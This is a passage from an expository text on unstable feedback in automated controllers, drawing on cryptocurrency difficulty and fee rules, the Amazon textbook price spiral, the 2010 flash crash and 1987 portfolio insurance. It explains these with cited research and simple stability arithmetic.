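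For single products measured weekly, the formula comes much closer. It gave a ratio of 2.92 for one shop, and the highest of the six ratios at the European store was 3.04. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the formula assumes that a shop can order any amount and that store had to order whole cases. The formula's simplest assumption, that weekly sales are independent of one another, is also uncommon in practice. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a study of 1,798 products from a European retailer in which it held for only 16.3 percent. Another 30.3 percent fitted the model that Lee and colleagues used, in which one week's demand is correlated with the next week's.

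Field data can't confirm the main finding of the Beer Game, that people give too little weight to goods already on order. A firm that forgets its outstanding orders and a firm that rationally expects higher sales can have the same figures in their accounts. The data do show that amplification is avoidable, because 35 percent of the firms Bray and Mendelson studied had none. In their model, a firm smooths its orders when idle or overstretched capacity costs it more than having the wrong amount of stock.

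Firms also differ too much for an average to predict how much any one firm will amplify. The standard deviation of amplification across firms was nearly three times the mean, and only 24 percent of firms fell between half and twice the mean. To learn whether new ordering software makes its orders less steady, a company should therefore compare the orders it places using the software with its own earlier orders, for the same products and over periods of the same length.

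## Field evidence: cryptocurrency rules that set difficulty and fees

Outsiders can compare how a cryptocurrency network behaves before and after a rule change, which they can't do from company accounts. The code for the network's automatic controllers is public, and a public ledger records almost everything they measure, every correction they make and when each new rule takes effect. The main gap is the amount of computing power working for a network, which nobody records and researchers have to infer from how quickly new blocks appear.

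### A lottery with a ten-minute target

Bitcoin's ledger grows one block, or batch of transactions, at a time. Miners compete to add the next block by having computers make guesses, each with a minute chance of winning. The winner receives a prize in new bitcoins plus the fees that users attach to their transactions. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the prize was 3.125 bitcoins and fees averaged only 0.021.

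Difficulty measures how many guesses it takes, on average, to win. Blocks arrive faster when more computers join, but the network aims for one every ten minutes. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software therefore sets

new difficulty = old difficulty × 10 minutes / average time between blocks

and limits any single change to a factor of four. If blocks have been taking 12.5 minutes, difficulty falls by 20 percent. That brings them back to ten minutes, provided computing power stays the same.

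A 20 percent cut in difficulty raises the expected reward per guess by 25 percent, so miners may switch on idle machines. In *A Lucas Critique of the Difficulty Adjustment Algorithm of the Bitcoin System*, Hashimoto (2019) applied Robert Lucas's objection to macroeconomic policy to Bitcoin's difficulty rule. The rule estimates computing power from past data, but the new difficulty changes how much power miners supply.

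### Why the elasticity has to stay below one

Measure difficulty and computing power relative to the levels at which blocks take ten minutes. The average time between blocks is then 10 minutes × difficulty / power. Putting this into the rule gives

new difficulty = old computing power

Let e be the elasticity of computing power with respect to the reward per guess. If difficulty is 1 percent too high, computing power is about e percent too low, and so is the next difficulty. Each adjustment therefore multiplies a small deviation by −e. The swings die out if e is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Whether price swings die out in the cobweb model similarly depends on a ratio of elasticities.

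The result also follows from the loop gain limit of 2 for a controller that responds to the current gap. Bitcoin's rule alone has a loop gain of 1 because each adjustment is designed to close the whole gap. Miners' responses add e, so 1 + e must stay below 2.

The table starts with a difficulty that is 10 percent too high. It assumes that the elasticity stays the same however far difficulty moves.

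| Adjustment period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5: difficulty, % from balance | +10 | −4.7 | +2.4 | −1.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| e = 0.5: minutes per block | 11.5 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| e = 1.5: difficulty, % from balance | +10 | −13.3 | +23.9 | −27.5 | +62.0 | −51.5 |
| e = 1.5: minutes per block | 12.7 | 7.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 33.4 | 1.6 |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the fourfold limit stops the swings from growing, but the average time between blocks alternates forever between 1.6 and 52 minutes. Because the rule adjusts difficulty every 2,016 blocks rather than every two weeks, a fast phase lasts about two days and a slow one lasts 73.

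In *An Economic Analysis of Difficulty Adjustment Algorithms in Proof-of-Work Blockchain Systems*, Noda, Okumura and Hashimoto (2025) show that Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment rule is unstable when the elasticity of the hash rate with respect to mining rewards is high. They warn that a sharp fall in Bitcoin's price could therefore disrupt the system. An earlier version of the paper put the threshold for instability at an elasticity of exactly 1.

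### How strongly miners respond

Bitcoin's stability therefore depends on the size of the elasticity. Kawaguchi and Noda estimated it in *Miners' Reward Elasticity and Stability of Competing Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* using halvings, which are scheduled cuts in the reward for mining a block. The reward halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years, on a schedule that Bitcoin's designer fixed at the start. In 2020 it fell from 12.5 coins to 6.25. Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin SV, two smaller currencies that split off from Bitcoin, follow the same schedule and use the same mining machines. Their halvings came on 8 and 10 April and Bitcoin's on 11 May, so each currency's reward dropped relative to the others at a different time.

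Kawaguchi and Noda studied about three months around these dates, a period short enough to treat the stock of machines as fixed. Because computing power cannot be observed, they chose the elasticities that made the recorded block times most likely. The table shows the percentage change in each network's power when the reward in the left-hand column rises by 1 percent.

| Reward that rises by 1 percent | Bitcoin's power | Bitcoin Cash's power | Bitcoin SV's power |
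|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | +0.63 | −3.98 | −3.19 |
| Bitcoin Cash | −0.24 | +5.39 | −1.54 |
| Bitcoin SV | −0.22 | −1.22 | +4.87 |

Bitcoin's elasticity of 0.63 (standard error about 0.10) is below the limit, while the smaller currencies' elasticities are far above it. A modest shift of machines out of Bitcoin is a very large change for them, since Bitcoin Cash's usual mining power was only about 3 percent of Bitcoin's.

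If Bitcoin Cash had used Bitcoin's rule with an elasticity of 5.39, a difficulty 10 percent too high would have led to one 40 percent too low and then, after a fourfold increase, to one 139 percent too high. If the elasticity held over that range, each block would then have taken 44 hours, and the 2,016 blocks before the next correction would have taken ten years. *Algorithmic Competition and Coordination Failure between Cryptocurrencies* (Kawaguchi and Noda, 2021) reports a similar outcome from a fuller simulation. In the simulation, miners leaving Bitcoin after its halving moved to Bitcoin Cash in large numbers, the next difficulty was too high, and the network never completed another 2,016 blocks. Bitcoin SV collapsed in the same way.

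The smaller networks' better-designed difficulty rules can also help stabilize Bitcoin, whose own rule is cruder. When mining Bitcoin becomes more rewarding, machines leave Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin SV. The faster rules on those networks soon lower their difficulty, which draws some of the machines back. With the elasticities in the table, a 1 percent rise in Bitcoin's reward raises its computing power by only about 0.28 percent once the other two networks have adjusted. In Kawaguchi and Noda's simulations, Bitcoin's block times oscillated without settling only when its own elasticity reached about 1.5.

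### What could push Bitcoin over the limit

Garratt and van Oordt (2020), in *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work Based Cryptocurrencies*, find that specialized equipment makes computing power less responsive to falls in a cryptocurrency's price. A miner who has already paid for a machine with no other use will keep it running as long as its earnings cover the electricity. Computing power could respond much more strongly to a price fall if many miners were barely covering their electricity costs at the same time.

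Future halvings may leave Bitcoin's block prize too small to cover miners' electricity. It would then be profitable to leave machines idle after each block until enough new fees have accumulated, a delay researchers call a mining gap. In 2028 the prize will fall to about 1.56 bitcoins. For miners who just break even at that prize, a 1 percent rise in difficulty adds about 0.016 bitcoins to the electricity cost of a block, while ten minutes of waiting adds about 0.015 bitcoins in fees, by Kılıç and Akar's estimate. Covering the added cost would take roughly ten more minutes of waiting, so a 1 percent rise in difficulty could roughly double the time between blocks.

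Fees left over from earlier blocks shorten the wait somewhat. But if Bitcoin's price and fees stay constant and no miner enters or leaves after 2026, Kılıç and Akar's model still implies an elasticity of about 60 when the gap first appears in 2028. Difficulty would then be unstable until 2059. If miners can enter and leave freely, the halvings drive some out and the rest remain profitable for longer. Under their central cost estimate, the gap then appears only in 2056 and difficulty stays stable. If electricity cost ten times as much as hardware, the gap would appear in 2044 and difficulty would be unstable until 2055.

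These are scenarios, not forecasts. The model also gives all miners the same costs, so they all stop and start together. Differences in costs would spread out their decisions and probably weaken the response. But after a halving, the network could stay close to the dangerous scenario for a while, because miners do not immediately withdraw machines they have already bought.

*Mind the Gap in the Mining Game* (Kim and Seo, 2024) derives the same stability condition for a small number of large miners. When there is a mining gap, difficulty settles only if the fees that accumulate in one target interval exceed the fixed part of the reward. In the paper's example, the fixed part is 1.5 times those fees, so each adjustment reverses a small deviation and makes it 1.5 times as large. Difficulty ends up alternating between two levels.

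### Bitcoin Cash's daily rhythm

Bitcoin Cash replaced its first difficulty rule in November 2017, three months after splitting from Bitcoin. The new rule adjusted difficulty after every block, based on average computing power over the previous 144 blocks, or about one day. Blocks still arrived every ten minutes on average each day, but *Unstable Throughput* (Ilie, Werner and colleagues, 2020) found that within each day, some hours had many blocks and others had none. A burst tended to be followed by another 24 hours later, a pattern that Bitcoin's blocks did not show.

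The rhythm came from the combination of a moving average and miners who switch currencies for profit:

1. Bitcoin Cash becomes slightly more profitable than Bitcoin, perhaps because its price rises, and switching miners move in.
2. Blocks arrive quickly. Difficulty rises only gradually, because most of the 144 blocks in the average date from before the miners came.
3. Difficulty eventually rises enough to drive the switching miners away. The remaining miners face a difficulty that is too high for them, and blocks arrive slowly.
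4. About a day after the burst, its fast blocks drop out of the average. Difficulty falls, the switching miners return and the cycle repeats.

Suppose 30 of the 144 blocks took two minutes each and the others took ten. The total is 1,200 minutes instead of 1,440, so the rule's estimate of computing power is 20 percent above normal. When ten-minute blocks replace those 30 in the calculation a day later, difficulty falls by 17 percent, even if no computing power has left the network that day. Similarly, the shop that forecast sales with a five-week average cut its order when a busy week dropped out of the average.

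Kawaguchi and Noda give the stability limit of the 144-block rule as an elasticity of 144, far above their estimate of 5.39. A stable system can still show the daily rhythm because it can take a long time to settle. Under the 144-block rule, the deviation in difficulty is −e times the average of the last 144 deviations, where e is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 5.39, this equation gives swings that repeat about every 28 hours, each 70 percent as large as the one before. Price changes and luck in finding blocks constantly start new swings. At an elasticity of 50, the swings would repeat every 24.5 hours and keep more than 99 percent of their size each time. Miners who move all their machines as soon as one currency pays a few percent more could well produce an elasticity that high for a few hours.

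The rhythm made users wait longer for blocks, which the daily average did not show. Suppose 120 of a day's 144 blocks arrive in six hours, one every three minutes, and the other 24 arrive over the remaining 18 hours, one every 45 minutes. The average interval is still ten minutes. But three-quarters of the day falls in the slow phase, so someone who sends a payment at a random time waits about 35 minutes on average for the next block. With steady computing power, the average wait would be ten minutes.

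The miners who caused this cycle also benefited from it. They mined Bitcoin Cash when its difficulty was low and left the high-difficulty periods to the miners who stayed.

### A rule without a window

On 15 November 2020, Bitcoin Cash switched to a difficulty rule called ASERT. The aims listed in its specification, *2020-NOV-15 ASERT Difficulty Adjustment Algorithm (aserti3-2d)* (freetrader, Toomim and colleagues, 2020), include ending the oscillation, narrowing the profit advantage of miners who switch between chains, and bringing waiting times closer to ten minutes.

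ASERT compares the number of blocks since a fixed starting point with the number there should have been at one every ten minutes. The formula is

difficulty = starting difficulty × 2^(time ahead of schedule / 2 days)

Difficulty depends only on the chain's total lead or lag against its schedule. It is double its starting value when the chain is two days ahead and half when the chain is two days behind. A burst of fast blocks raises difficulty once, when it occurs, and has no separate effect a day later because the rule has no moving window for those blocks to drop out of.

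The rule also makes small corrections: a block that takes 20 minutes instead of 10 lowers difficulty by only 0.24 percent. With an elasticity of 5.39, each block on average closes about 1.5 percent of a small gap between difficulty and its proper level, so difficulty returns to that level without overshooting. An early version of Kawaguchi and Noda's work put ASERT's stability limit at an elasticity of 575. The journal version, *Miners' Reward Elasticity and Stability of Competing Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, finds it stable at any elasticity. Under either result, ASERT is stable at elasticities far above those estimated for real miners.

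Ilie and colleagues tested a closely related exponential rule against the 144-block average over 100,000 simulated blocks. They added two groups of switching miners, each with four times the computing power of the loyal miners. One group moved in at full strength once profitability rose by 5 percent, and the other responded more gradually. The moving average again produced a 24-hour rhythm, but the exponential rule did not. The average time between blocks differed by less than 1 percent, at 604 seconds under the moving average and 600 under the exponential rule, so comparing only those averages would have missed the rhythm.

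Records from the real network are less conclusive. A forum thread, *ASERT: Before and After*, compares 157,617 blocks under the old rule with the first 14,337 under ASERT, up to 23 February 2021. Difficulty was somewhat smoother after the change. The average block interval again does not distinguish the two rules, because ASERT produced 14,337 blocks in 100 days, almost exactly one every ten minutes, and the old rule had also met its target.

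Finding a block is random, so even with constant computing power and perfect difficulty, about one block in 400 would take over an hour, or one every three days at 144 blocks a day. The thread's author reports that users had noticed some blocks still taking an hour or longer and wondered whether ASERT was meeting its goals, but such blocks aren't evidence of a faulty rule. A better test would be whether long gaps still cluster at 24-hour intervals, as they did before. The comparison also covers only 100 days, which included large market movements, and no similar currency kept the old rule to serve as a control.

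Bitcoin itself still uses its original difficulty rule. Kawaguchi and Noda recommend an upgrade, and a 2022 version of their paper estimates that it would improve the mining market's energy consumption rate by 2.9 percent. Noda and colleagues point out that miners with high running costs profit from unstable difficulty and may oppose a reform that would help users. These miners would lose money at a constant difficulty but can switch on their machines whenever mining becomes unusually easy.

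### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that also runs programs for its users, has a controller that sets a price. Since 2021 each transaction has had to pay a base fee, which the network then destroys. The aim is for blocks to be half full on average, leaving room for bursts of demand. After every block, the software sets

new fee = old fee × [1 + 1/8 × (block size − target) / target]

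A full block, which is twice the target size, raises the fee by 12.5 percent, and an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. If a 1 percent higher fee drives away E percent of transactions, each block multiplies a small deviation of the fee from its equilibrium by 1 − E/8. The fee overshoots if E is above 8 and fails to settle if E is above 16.

Demand can be that sensitive when many users are willing to pay nearly the same amount, because a small rise in the fee then drives most of them away together. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 3,000 transactions compete for each block of up to 1,000, and the most their senders will pay is spread evenly between 200 and 230. A fee of 225 would leave 500 transactions, enough to fill half the block. At that fee the elasticity is 45, nearly three times the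 limit. Here is what happens if the fee starts at 224.

| Block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | 224 | 230 | 203 | 229 | 208 | 234 | 205 | 230 | 202 | 227 | 217 | 244 |
| Percent full | 60 | 4 | 100 | 14 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 32 | 100 | 0 |

Demand never changes, and the average block is 51 percent full, almost exactly the 50 percent target, but no block after the first is close to half full. The fee fluctuates much less than block fullness does. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the fee eventually stays within 12.5 percent of the level at which blocks would be half full (here, between 197 and 253).

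The researchers also prove that the fee can become chaotic, as the bids of simulated advertisers can. A theorem guarantees chaos in systems of this kind if they have a cycle that repeats every three updates. For any step size, however small, the researchers construct a spread of users' valuations that meets a version of this condition. Reducing the step size below one-eighth would therefore rule out chaos in some markets but not all.

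Whether the fee settles depends on market conditions. If just enough transactions arrive to fill each block, and the amounts users will pay are spread evenly over a range whose width is at least 14 percent of the median, the fee is certain to settle. Heavier demand or a narrower range makes instability more likely. In simulations with random arrivals, runs of alternating full and empty blocks became more common when demand was noisier or more transactions were waiting at the start. Later research found the same alternation on the real network.

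### On target on average

In a second article, *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022), Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues asked whether blocks still average half full when the fee is chaotic. They found that the long-run average is never below this half-full target and never more than about 6.3 percent above it.

If the fee stays within bounds, its increases and decreases have to cancel out over time. A full block multiplies the fee by 1.125 and an empty one by 0.875. The product is 0.984, so equal numbers of full and empty blocks would push the fee down. It takes about 53 full blocks for every 47 empty ones to hold the fee steady, and average use is therefore above target, by 6.3 percent in this worst case. The observed excess was 2.9 percent at first and fell to 2.0 percent after September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining to create blocks and began producing them at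 regular intervals.

An exponential version of the rule removes the excess by multiplying the fee by 1.125 after a full block and dividing it by 1.125 after an empty one. Ethereum chose an exponential rule for the separate bulk data fee it added in March 2024. But an exponential rule corrects only the average, so full and empty blocks can still alternate.

ASERT and Ethereum's base fee both respond to an accumulated error, like the integral rule that Phillips tried on a model economy. ASERT uses the total time the chain is ahead of or behind schedule, and Ethereum's fee reflects the sum of past differences between block size and target. As long as that total stays within bounds, the average error must approach zero, or nearly zero in Ethereum's case, even if the system keeps swinging between extremes. An average on target is therefore no evidence that such a controller is stable. Detecting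 swings requires measuring variation over periods shorter than the swings, which means hours for Bitcoin Cash and single blocks for Ethereum.

### Miners are unusually quick

Few participants in other markets can respond as fast as miners. Hashimoto notes that they adjust their output by turning machines on and off. They can also calculate the expected reward for each guess from public data, and moving a machine from Bitcoin to Bitcoin Cash costs almost nothing. A shop's customers may not notice a price change for days, and a factory can't double its workforce overnight. A rule that oscillates when miners respond to it might therefore settle with slower participants.

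A slower response is not always safer, however. The elasticity in Bitcoin's stability condition counts only the response within one adjustment period. A response that takes longer arrives after the controller has adjusted difficulty again, which adds delay. Kawaguchi and Noda's estimates cover only three months, so they leave out slow responses such as buying new machines. Bitcoin's elasticity could be higher over a year than over two weeks.

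The estimates also describe miners as a group. Kawaguchi and Noda at first attributed Bitcoin's low elasticity to loyal miners. In a forum thread titled *Empirical analysis of the ASERT's performance*, a reader objected that most miners work through large pools that divide their power among currencies. One of the researchers agreed that claims about individual miners were conjecture. A pool might also keep mining Bitcoin at a temporary loss to protect the currency's value. If so, the low elasticity reflects a choice that a few large pools could reverse, and the evidence from 2020 would not show how they would act if the price fell severely.

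## Case reports: trading and pricing software that fed on its own effects

Cryptocurrency ledgers record nearly every correction a controller makes, but when private trading or pricing software goes wrong, investigators usually have to reconstruct its behaviour from prices, order records and whatever its owners disclose. In one case, a web page and some arithmetic were enough to reconstruct what the software had done.

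### A book for $23 million

In spring 2011, a biologist in Michael Eisen's lab at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he watched the two new copies' prices until he could work out the rules behind them. Once a day, a program used by one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other new copy. A few hours later, the other seller, bordeebook, raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

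Each program set its price based on its rival's, and each increase led the rival to raise its own price in turn. Each daily round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. This rule closely fits the recorded prices. Eight rounds starting from $3,536,675.57, a price Eisen noted early on, give $23.7 million, the peak on 18 April.

One seller's program was set to price slightly below its rival and the other's to price 27 percent above, and no prices above zero satisfy both targets. The table shows bordeebook's price under different settings, starting from $134.97.

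| Rounds | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual markup, 27.06% | $135 | $1,455 | $15,700 | $169,000 | $1.8 million | $19.7 million |
| Markup of 10% | $135 | $344 | $878 | $2,238 | $5,707 | $14,552 |
| Markup of 0.1% | $135 | $134 | $133 | $132 | $131 | $130 |
| Actual markup, $200 cap | $135 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |

A smaller markup slows the growth but stops it only below about 0.17 percent, where profnath's discount outweighs the markup. A price cap works at any markup, and only one seller has to set one. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $200, profnath's price would have stopped at $199.66.

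On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's, so its program was still using the rule that had helped cause the spiral. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, which would explain the large markup.

### A seller that measured trading volume

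On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about twenty minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, led the fall. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to a program selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a mutual fund company. According to their joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

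On an ordinary day, high volume suggests that a market can absorb a large sale. But the program's own sales counted as volume, and so did every resale of the same contracts. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much. According to the joint report, shortly before the low these firms traded about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing contracts to one another, and the selling program treated that volume as a sign that it could sell faster.

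Suppose other trading stays constant and each contract the program sells leads to n trades within the minute, counting the original sale. The loop's gain, a measure of its strength, is then 0.09n.

| Trades per contract sold | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop gain | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Eventual selling rate, compared with no feedback | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 10 times | grows until the order is complete |

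The program's selling accelerates without limit only if each contract it sells changes hands more than eleven times within the minute. Below that point, the feedback still speeds up the sale, but the rate levels off. The actual loop gain is unknown because the count of 27,000 trades doesn't separate out resales of the program's own contracts.

By 2:45:28 pm Eastern time, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and returned to their pre-crash level about ten minutes later.

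The selling program kept running after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes beforehand, or about 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, at about 6,700 a minute, while prices were rising. Fast selling alone therefore can't have caused the crash. It did much more damage when buyers were scarce than after they returned.

### Who or what else could have caused the flash crash

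Kirilenko and colleagues tested the suspicion that high-frequency traders had behaved abnormally, using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They picked out 16 very active accounts that normally held few contracts, and compared their trading on 6 May with the three days before. The relationship between price changes and these accounts' holdings did not change during the crash. Together the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts while prices fell considerably further.

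These findings suggest that programs that had caused no trouble on the previous three days could contribute to a crash without changing their behaviour. This is compatible with the feedback account, but the study did not test whether rising volume made the large seller sell faster.

CME Group, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, objected that the seller was too small to blame. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the seller made less than 5 percent of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that more than half of its selling came as prices rose. The second point is a serious problem for any account that relies on the seller alone. The first is weaker, because a program that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume makes only 4.5 percent of current sales if volume has since doubled. Its share also shrinks whenever others resell its contracts, although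 those resales don't add to the number that long-term buyers must eventually take. CME Group also had its reputation at stake. CME Group (2015) stated that regulators agreed the futures market had not caused the crash, even though the joint report's account starts with a sale in that market.

In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used a formula calibrated on ordinary sales of individual shares to predict that an order of this size would lower prices by 0.6 percent. The E-mini fell by 5.1 percent. They suggest that the speed of the sale explains the difference, because the order took about 20 minutes, while two orders of similar size in earlier months had taken five and six hours. If the temporary effect on price is proportional to speed, selling fifteen times as fast would turn 0.6 percent into about 9 percent, which is more than the actual fall. The estimate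 is rough, but it points to selling speed, which the volume rule controlled. Kyle and Obizhaeva also suggest that prices may have recovered while the sale continued because traders first took the rapid selling as a sign that terrible news was coming, then changed their minds when none came.

Menkveld and Yueshen's article, also called *The Flash Crash*, puts more weight on the links between markets. Normally, when the E-mini becomes cheaper than the shares it represents, traders buy it and sell the shares, which spreads a large sale over both markets. Their evidence suggests that this trading broke down, leaving the seller to rely on buyers in a single market. In that case, each contract sold would have moved the price further, whatever was driving the pace of selling.

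Five years after the crash, prosecutors and the CFTC also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. He had used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to give others a false impression of supply. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that his false orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all E-mini sell orders on the day of the crash. The program changed them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. He agreed to pay over $38 million and admitted contributing to the imbalance between buy and sell orders. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he also pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, in part because he had helped the government identify other cheats, as the Los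 Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

Sarao's admission in court does not establish how much his false orders affected the market. He cancelled them at 2:40 pm, before the steepest part of the fall. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied order records to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and find the data consistent with a large sale in an already nervous market, though they can't rule out that a program reacted to his orders. Even if one did, spoofing would explain the initial disturbance but not how it grew.

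### Rules that sell because prices have fallen

Portfolio insurance, which some large US investors used in the 1980s, responded directly to prices, which the 2010 program ignored. It aimed to limit a fund's losses by selling shares as the market fell and buying them back as it rose. One simple version holds shares worth three times the fund's cushion, the amount by which the fund's value exceeds a guaranteed minimum. A fund worth $100 million with a minimum of $80 million holds $60 million in shares. If the market falls by 10 percent, the shares are worth $54 million and the fund $94 million. The cushion is now $14 million, so the fund must sell $12 million worth of shares to reduce its holding to $42 million.

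For a single fund this is a sensible correction, but if many funds do it, their sales lower the prices that determine their next sales. Suppose each 1 percent fall prompts enough selling to lower prices by another g percent. If g is below 1, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − g), so a 5 percent fall becomes 10 percent at g = 0.5 and 25 percent at g = 0.8. If g is 1 or more, prices keep falling until the sellers run out of shares or other buyers step in. Kyle and Obizhaeva cite research by Tuzun that found that certain funds holding financial shares were close to g = 1 in 2008 and 2009. A 1 percent fall would have led these funds to sell about $1 billion of shares, and by the invariance formula those sales would have lowered prices by about another 1 percent.

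On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 percent. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Nicholas Brady chaired, found that bad trade figures and a tax proposal had started prices falling the week before. Portfolio insurers' formulas then required them to sell $20 billion to $30 billion within a few days, more than they could carry out. Kyle and Obizhaeva put the actual sales over four days at $13.75 billion. Other investors knew that more selling was coming and sold first, which pushed prices down and increased the sales that the formulas required.

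The insurers sold mainly futures in Chicago. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares in New York, which spread the fall to that market. Between 11:40 am and 2 pm on the 19th, insurers made about 41 percent of futures sales (not counting market makers), and the Dow fell by almost 9 percent. After 2 pm, delays in New York's electronic order system discouraged the traders who linked the two markets. Without their purchases, futures fell far below the value of the shares. The gap then deterred potential share buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 more points before the close.

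By midday on Tuesday both markets were close to failure. The task force credits the recovery to companies that announced they would buy back their own shares. The announced buybacks eventually totaled more than $6 billion, and the Dow rose by 170 points between 2 pm and 3:30 pm. Unlike the insurers, these companies had a reason to buy when prices were low. The Federal Reserve had also promised that morning to supply the financial system with cash.

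Many economists doubted that portfolio insurance could have caused such a large fall, since the insurers sold only about 0.6 percent of the market's total value. By the usual estimate, selling 1 percent of a company's shares lowers their price by at most 1 percent, so these sales should have lowered prices by at most 0.6 percent. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that this reasoning fails for the market as a whole, where bets play out in a day rather than the months they take in a typical stock. By their calculation, selling 5 percent of a day's volume in index futures is like selling 5 percent of one stock's daily volume every day for 225 days.

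Their formula predicts that the insurers' sales would cause a 17 percent fall, compared with an actual fall of 32 percent over the week. Using longer periods to estimate normal trading lowers the prediction to as little as 12 percent. Even by this estimate, about half or more of the crash came from something else, such as bad news, anticipatory selling or the breakdown of links between markets. The calculation is also not wholly independent of the official account, because Kyle was on the task force's staff. He also co-wrote the account-level study of the 2010 crash.

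Cryptocurrency exchanges let traders buy coins with borrowed money, and to protect the lender, their software closes a position when the trader's own money is nearly gone. A trader who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of coins reaches that point if the price falls by around 9 percent. A trader who puts up only $5 of the $100 reaches it after a fall of around 4 percent. Forced sales from the most indebted traders can push the price down to the level at which the software closes the next group's positions.

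On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs of 100 percent on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices dropped sharply. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in forced closures of leveraged positions in about a day. On the exchange Binance, the price of USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued tokens that customers had pledged as collateral at its own market price, so sales on the exchange could reduce the measured value of that collateral and trigger more forced closures.

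The cascade slowed as the most indebted positions disappeared. Some exchanges also closed profitable bets against the market and matched them with the losing positions, so that they did not have to sell more coins to the public. The $19 billion is a poor measure of the feedback because it counts the full value of positions, including some that were betting on a fall, and because some exchanges publish only part of their closures. The tariff threat would also have lowered prices somewhat without any forced sales.

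### What a trading halt can do

The recovery after the five-second pause in 2010 is the usual evidence that trading halts work. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and trading restarted with an auction of the collected orders. CME Group credits this with bringing back buyers. If so, the pause helped by changing what buyers did rather than by slowing the large seller. The seller's program measured volume over a full minute, so five seconds without trades would have lowered its reading by about a twelfth.

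The timing of the recovery has another possible explanation. Aldrich and colleagues found that reported trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 grew increasingly out of date as the crash developed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust their data and returned when they could tell which prices were old. The researchers call this idea preliminary. The pause and the labelling came too close together to separate their effects using a single event, and the pause may have helped cause the labelling.

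Pausing one market also left others exposed. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 pm, after the E-mini pause, then fell to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Across the US market, more than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 pm levels. Many came from customers' stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level.

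A longer halt in 1987 interrupted the feedback loop but did not reduce the sales that portfolio insurers' formulas required. On Tuesday 20 October, the Chicago exchange suspended trading in S&P 500 futures at 12:15 pm, which cut most of the insurers off from the market. The Dow rose by 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 pm, the insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour.

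Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell first, since they may be unable to sell for hours once it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect because the limit seems to pull prices toward it. On 19 October 1987, the last 100 points of the early-afternoon fall came after reports that the New York exchange might close. The task force's timeline fits a rush to sell, but portfolio insurers were also selling heavily then, so the reports may have had little effect.

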